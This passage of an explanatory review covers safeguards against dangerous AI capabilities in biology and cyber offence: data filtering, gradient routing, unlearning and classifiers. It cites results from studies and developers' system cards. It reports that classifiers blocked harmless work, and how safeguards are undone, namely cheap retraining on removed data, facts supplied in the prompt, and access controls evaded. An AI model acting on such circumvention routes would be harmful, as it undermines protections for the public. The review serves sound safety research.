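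Here too, filtering mainly affected performance on the kind of data that was removed. The researchers measured how well a model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when the researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

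One family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78 percent of the largest model's decline in predicting the hidden letters of viral proteins. The unfiltered models had also predicted this family best, so performance on it had the most room to fall. When a filter removed only some families, models with 650 million weights still predicted most of the others about as well. In this respect, the models' knowledge of viral families was more like a collection of separate facts than a general skill.

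The filter was cheap to undo. Retraining on the missing sequences brought the largest model back to the level of the unfiltered one in 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Smaller models took less time and money. Retraining also made the models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins.

Part of the lost ability came back without any viral data. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of its gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral mutations, the same training closed 33 percent of the gap. The model had improved at the general skill of judging mutations and could apply it to proteins unlike any in its training data. However, the unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed well ahead.

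*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports similar problems with models of genomes. A filter can't keep out what a model can infer from the remaining data, and excluded knowledge sometimes returned quickly, for example when a model could generalise from one species to another in the same genus. Simple classifiers could also find traces of the excluded knowledge in the filtered models' internal activity.

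### Why the results differ

How hard a safeguard is to undo can be measured in training steps or in dollars, and the two can't be compared directly. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* lasts for 10,000 steps, which sounds stronger than a safeguard that costs less than $80 to undo, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would also cost less than $100 if someone already had suitable text.

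Comparing how much material each model needed is more useful. Two other studies also provide these amounts. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, left biology articles out of a small model's training on Wikipedia, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with a model of about 1 billion weights. The amount in the table for the protein model is converted from the computing it used.

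| Study | Material left out | Test of recovery | Tokens of relevant material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Predicting hidden amino acids | 800 million to 1.3 billion |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dual-use biology | Multiple-choice questions | Resisted up to 305 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology articles | Predicting Wikipedia's biology articles | 85 million |
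| Glarou and Jaggi, token filtering | Medical tokens | Predicting medical papers | 0.23 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | Medical documents | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million |

By this measure, the protein filter took the most material to undo and the medical filters took the least. The medical filters included the token filtering that caused a large compute slowdown in Rathi and Radford's experiment, so a large slowdown doesn't necessarily mean a filter is hard to undo.

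The choice of test probably explains much of this range. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages but tested recovery on research papers. The unfiltered model had learned medicine but probably had little practice with the style of research papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning that style. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for both training and testing, so their model had less to gain from learning a style. It needed 85 million tokens, more than 60 percent of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the full training set. This looks like ordinary learning rather than the recovery of hidden knowledge.

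A model can also predict text on a subject well but do relatively poorly on questions about it. Glarou and Jaggi went further than filtering the documents by also training the model away from medical text once every 50 steps of pretraining. This raised the amount of material needed for recovery from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, with little change in general performance. After longer retraining, both this model and the one trained with filtering alone predicted medical papers better than the unfiltered model had, but the model with the extra training did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone.

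A retrained model might regain a statistical ability steadily but recover facts only where the new material contains them. Any additional viral sequence can help a protein model learn the patterns of that sequence's family. A factual exam question depends on a particular fact, which may appear in only a few of the retraining documents or in none.

The evidence on scale is mixed. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments on protein models, recovery took more training for larger models, even as a share of pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share. The two trends aren't directly comparable, because Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data.

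How easily people can get the missing data may matter more to a developer than any of this. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, so anyone with a modest budget can train a model on what the filter left out. Expert text about a dangerous procedure may be much harder to find, so collecting the same number of tokens could be far more difficult.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

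Filtering depends on labels, and good labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 percent of the relevant documents only when set so strictly that most of the documents it flagged were harmless. A more lenient filter misses more of the relevant documents, and the model learns from them.

Gradient routing takes a different approach, letting the model read everything while controlling which weights learn from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and then changes all the weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the text. In its simplest form, a biology document changes the weights as follows:

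θ_bio ← θ_bio − η∇L, while θ_rest stays the same

θ_bio is a small set of weights reserved for biology, θ_rest is all the others, ∇L is the gradient and η sets the size of the change. After training, the developer sets θ_bio to zero.

The method can work even when many documents have no label. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Afterwards, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among the words most closely tied to that number, although the researchers had routed only "California". They call this absorption. Once some weights have specialised in a subject, the model uses them to predict related text, which leaves the other weights with less to learn from that text.

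Their test with a larger model had modest results. They routed 20 words related to virology to part of a model with 0.7 billion weights and then deleted that part. Loss rose by 1.69 on text related to WMDP's biology questions, but by 1.94 on general text. The researchers repaired the model with a little general training and then retrained it on two documents about the unwanted subject. The remaining increase was 0.18 on that subject and 0.03 on general text, so the effect was now selective but much weaker.

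The 2025 method of Shilov and colleagues, selective gradient masking, separates the two sets of weights more strictly:

| Type of text | Weights used to read it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the biology weights |
| Labelled as something else | All except the biology weights | All except the biology weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second rule makes the model practise working without its biology weights, so deleting them later does less damage.

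To test the method with missing labels, the researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to remove. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1 percent of what the unlabelled text could have taught had reached the other weights. If they had instead filtered out only the labelled Spanish before training, the model would have learned normally from all of the unlabelled text. Leakage into the other weights was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

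On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than either of two filters for the same general performance. One filter discarded only biology articles, while the other also discarded medicine, chemistry and earth science. Retraining took 350 steps to restore the biology, the same as for the stricter filter, compared with 50 steps for a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. The method needed about 5 or 6 percent more computing to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, the model could still use facts that someone put in its prompt.

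Roland and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 by adding a separate small module to each MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch the modules on or off in any combination, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. With complete labels, the results were close to those of training separate filtered models. With half the labels missing, a model with its modules off predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through, so filtering had removed much less. Roland and colleagues warn that abilities that overlap too much may be impossible to separate by any method.

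Lisp is the most interesting of the four subjects here because writing programs is a skill. But the researchers measured only how well their models predicted Lisp code. The module could have held facts about Lisp's syntax and library functions, the ability to write Lisp programs, or both. The rest of the model had learned from code in other languages, so it probably kept much of its general programming skill. As with Python, testing the model with a Lisp manual in the prompt would help show what it had lost.

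## Which dangerous capabilities could be removed without losing useful ones?

Whether a removable module holds facts or a skill matters much more for safety in virology and cybersecurity than in Lisp, since few people would mind a model that writes Lisp. A developer can keep rare facts out of a model, but can't remove a skill that ordinary work also uses without harming that work. How much removal could achieve therefore depends on what each dangerous capability consists of. The table roughly sorts these capabilities.

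| Unwanted capability | Rare facts needed | General skill needed | Probable effect of removing the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing a private person's address | The address | Almost none | Ends it at almost no cost |
| Helping someone make a known biological weapon | Many, mostly from specialist papers | Planning and troubleshooting, plus the person's own laboratory skill | Weakens it, at a cost to virologists |
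| Designing a new biological weapon | Many of the same ones | Original research | Weakens it less, because a good researcher can fill some gaps |
| Breaking into computer systems | Some, such as details of known flaws | Programming and reading code | Small, unless programming suffers too |
| Using toxic language | Hardly any | Ordinary command of language | Almost none |

Anthropic also distinguishes known weapons from new ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but it couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a new one.

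### Biology at a desk

Biology is the most promising case for removing facts, because some of the specialised facts appear in few documents. But laboratory work also takes practical judgement, which the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) tries to measure with questions about solving problems in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the best model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas of expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of the virologists.

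Guessing can't explain the model's score. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer must identify every true one, so a blind guess has at most about a 1 in 15 chance of being right. The virologists did poorly even though they could look things up. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. The test therefore seems to require knowledge that is hard to find, or skill in applying it, and a model's score doesn't show which of the two it has.

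Zhang and colleagues measured how much AI models help people who know little biology. They gave 57 novices difficult computer-based tasks from eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

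The models often did better alone than when the novices used them, so the models were supplying most of the ability. But they supplied facts and reasoning together. To find out how much the facts contributed, researchers would have to repeat the study with a capable model that had never learned virology.

### Biology in the laboratory

Making something requires hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble a standard procedure in virology. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

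Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored, more of the AI group got that far. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the results are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

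The novices often had bad instructions, so their lack of manual practice does not fully explain their results. If it did, they would be the opposite of H.M., whose hand improved although someone had to explain the task to him every day. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which people could do entirely at a computer, and ended with work at the bench.

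Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, but by the new count only 29 used the right materials with the right method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which made bench work seem to be the main obstacle, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. The 31 people who used the wrong materials or method might have failed at the bench anyway in some cases, so the exact effect of the bad advice is unknown.

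Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. A lack of hands-on skill is therefore less of a safeguard than the trial first suggested, and what a model knows matters more. Removing that knowledge can take away only the help the model adds. People would still have the internet, and five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed the core tasks.

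Better models may also be weak at another skill, deciding what to do next. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. They gave AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked for the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge.

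This is a small test from a company that works in the field, and each agent tried each task only once. But it is a fairly clear case of a model having facts without the skill to use them at the right time. A developer could try to keep models bad at choosing experiments, which would limit the design of new weapons, but drug researchers want models that choose experiments well.

Developers' own trials often test written work rather than laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how much the company's Beam model and another model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan for dangerous laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges that the trial didn't cover laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials, and that its results weren't statistically significant.

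### Cyber offence and ordinary programming

Attacking a computer system doesn't require manual skill, and a model can do much of the work itself. Most of the skill needed is also useful for defence. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of identifying a flaw in a program, which lets an attacker exploit it or a defender fix it. Even ordinary programmers have to recognise insecure code to avoid writing it. Attackers use some rare facts, such as the details of particular known flaws, but defenders need the same details to repair their systems.

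Unlearning experiments give mixed results on whether a model can lose cybersecurity knowledge and keep other computing knowledge. *AGT^AO* (2026) compares unlearning methods on a model with 7 billion weights, which originally scored 50.0 percent on university-level computer science questions. Removing cybersecurity knowledge with one method lowered the score to 15.0 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so that model had probably stopped giving usable answers. With the paper's own method, the score was 51.0 percent.

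*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) likewise reports a large drop in performance on offensive cybersecurity questions and little change on general computing questions. The results also depend on the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes a cybersecurity forget set that caused a large drop in general capabilities.

The two good results come from tests of knowledge. A model could still answer exam questions about computing after becoming worse at writing long programs or finding mistakes in them. A better experiment would give the unlearned model real programming tasks.

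Anthropic came closest to testing this on a leading model when it experimented with reducing the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training while leaving its other abilities alone. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model of the time, and the news site The Decoder reported a big improvement in coding. These results are encouraging, but Opus 4.7 might have been weaker than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks even without the reduction. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to compare two versions of Opus 4.7, one trained with the reduction and one without.

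Cyber ability rose again in later models. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests when both ran without safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. It also improved at coding, as one would expect if coding and cyber ability depend on much the same skill.

For these later models, the company relies heavily on classifiers, separate programs that watch for risky requests and block them. This avoids damaging the skill, but it can lower performance on harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. In a personal blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that in Anthropic's own results Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line,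 because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Even a program that only has to recognise cyber offence confuses it with ordinary work, so separating the two inside a model's weights may be even harder. Anthropic has stopped trying to block all cyber offence, and Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

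Bengio and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that leaving out data on entire fields of science or engineering can produce durable safeguards, while filtering for simple propensities or niche scientific topics does not. They leave open whether filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity.

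Filtering failed on niche topics, even though they look like small sets of rare facts, probably in part because the rest of the field stays in the training data. A model can infer some of the missing facts from what remains, as some models of genomes did. A filter that removes the whole field also removes the material for these inferences.

If this is right, the filters that last longest also do the most harm to legitimate users. Leaving out one dangerous procedure would barely affect them, but it might not work, because the model would still know everything related to it. Leaving out all of virology would work better, but the model would then be useless to someone developing a vaccine. Filtering single words instead of whole documents reduces the loss in neighbouring subjects, as Rathi and Radford found with medicine and biology, but it can't help a user who needs the missing subject.

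Casper and colleagues list several unanswered practical questions about filtering training data. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may need stricter filters than the small models used in most experiments. Training data comes in many languages, which makes it harder to filter completely. Filtering out one subject might also unexpectedly affect abilities in another. A developer may discover such problems only at the end of a long and costly training run.

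### What developers leave out of training

According to Rathi and Radford, most of the leading AI companies do some basic filtering of their training data for safety. Outsiders know little about what these filters remove. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that some developers reported filtering, including OpenAI for its gpt-oss models, but none described their methods, how much data they had removed or what difference this had made.

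Failures of filtering are hard to interpret when developers don't report how much data they removed. Casper and colleagues cite an evaluation in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, although filtering had worked well against biological knowledge in other models. The filter may have been too weak, or gpt-oss may have learned the material in some other way.

Some developers of specialised biology models have excluded some viral data from training. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data of Evo 2, a model of genomes, contains no genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants. The protein model ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI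 tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguard.

### Looking the facts up

Critics object that removing facts from a model achieves little if someone can put them in the prompt or let the model search for them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about dual-use biology when the prompt included the right abstract. Many current models can also search the web, so the user may not have to find the document.

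One reply is that searching well takes knowledge. Experts find answers in their own field more easily than other people do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may hold for language models. They know of no direct test in large models. The closest evidence is the link-following task in *SynthWorlds*, where models reached their targets much less often among invented names than among familiar ones. A model without knowledge of virology might search in the wrong places, although a patient user could let it try many times.

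Another reply is that imperfect removal can still be useful because it makes an attacker's work harder. How much harder is uncertain, because retraining takes few resources and Casper and colleagues don't know how much trouble an attacker would have finding the right text. Developers can also make retraining harder. Glarou and Jaggi trained models away from medical text during pretraining and found that making them resistant to retraining did less damage to other knowledge in larger models.

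Developers can combine removal with other safeguards, such as training a model to refuse and checking users' requests and the model's answers. If three safeguards each stop 90 percent of harmful attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, but that rises to one in ten if the same tricks work against all of them.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends several layers of defence for this reason, and counts filtering training data among the most durable. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can switch off the programs that check its inputs and outputs. Filtering is then one of the few layers left, but the user can supply the missing facts. Circuit breaking stopped models from using supplied facts until fine-tuning undid it. Casper and colleagues consider a lasting defence against this an unsolved problem.

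### Working the facts out

A capable model might also deduce what its developer removed. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that whales have lungs. If the model still knows that whales are mammals and that mammals have lungs, it can work out the answer. The developer could remove one of these facts, but the model needs both for other questions. Damaging its ability to combine facts would harm almost everything it does. Training it never to combine these two would only suppress the answer, and a user might get around this by rewording the question.

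This objection becomes stronger as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes before its release. A system capable of that can probably fill many gaps in a textbook. Casper and colleagues ask whether dangerous capabilities could emerge from harmless training data that would pass any filter, how much data this would take and how the answer changes with scale.

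Many facts, such as the year an organisation began, don't follow from other facts. Much of biology is similar. Researchers learn how a particular cell or virus behaves by doing experiments, and a model can't obtain the results by reasoning alone. It could propose the experiments, but someone would have to carry them out, and the results from *LabBench* suggest that even the best models often propose the wrong ones.

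Software is at the other extreme. What a program does follows from its code and the machine that runs it, so a model that can read the code may find a flaw that no document has described. Filtering the training data can't prevent this, because the data contained no facts about the flaw. Removing facts gives more protection when people can replace them only by experiment than when they can work them out from evidence they already have. This difference may matter more than the number of rare facts in each field.

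### Users who need the facts

Virologists, doctors and security engineers have good reasons to want the facts that a developer might remove. Bengio and colleagues say that unlearning can make models much safer but limits some beneficial uses. They add that excessive restrictions on cyber tools could weaken defence, partly because attackers can run capable open-weight models without oversight.

Developers could give different users different versions of a model. Roland and colleagues trained separate modules within the weights for subjects such as virology, and developers could switch these on only for approved users. Anthropic controls access outside the weights. Everyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with wider access. Since the full model still has the knowledge,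 this approach protects the public only as long as the weights stay private and the safeguards work.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes passed harmless requests to a less capable model, although they acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Two months later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company cut biology blocks by about 85 percent because of such mistakes, but continued to block dual-use work in virology and toxicology. A company can correct a classifier in this way within weeks, whereas restoring a subject left out of pretraining would require more training.

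Vetting users is difficult too, because a legitimate scientist and a dangerous one may ask the same questions. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a threat assessment in which Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more potent, and some scientists also run such experiments to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic concluded that researchers associated with hostile states routinely evade its access controls, and that it will have to verify who its users are and where they work.

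Nobody can run such checks on a model whose weights are public. Virologists who wanted to add the missing facts to an open-weight model would have to fine-tune it on papers that contain them, and anyone else with those papers could do the same.
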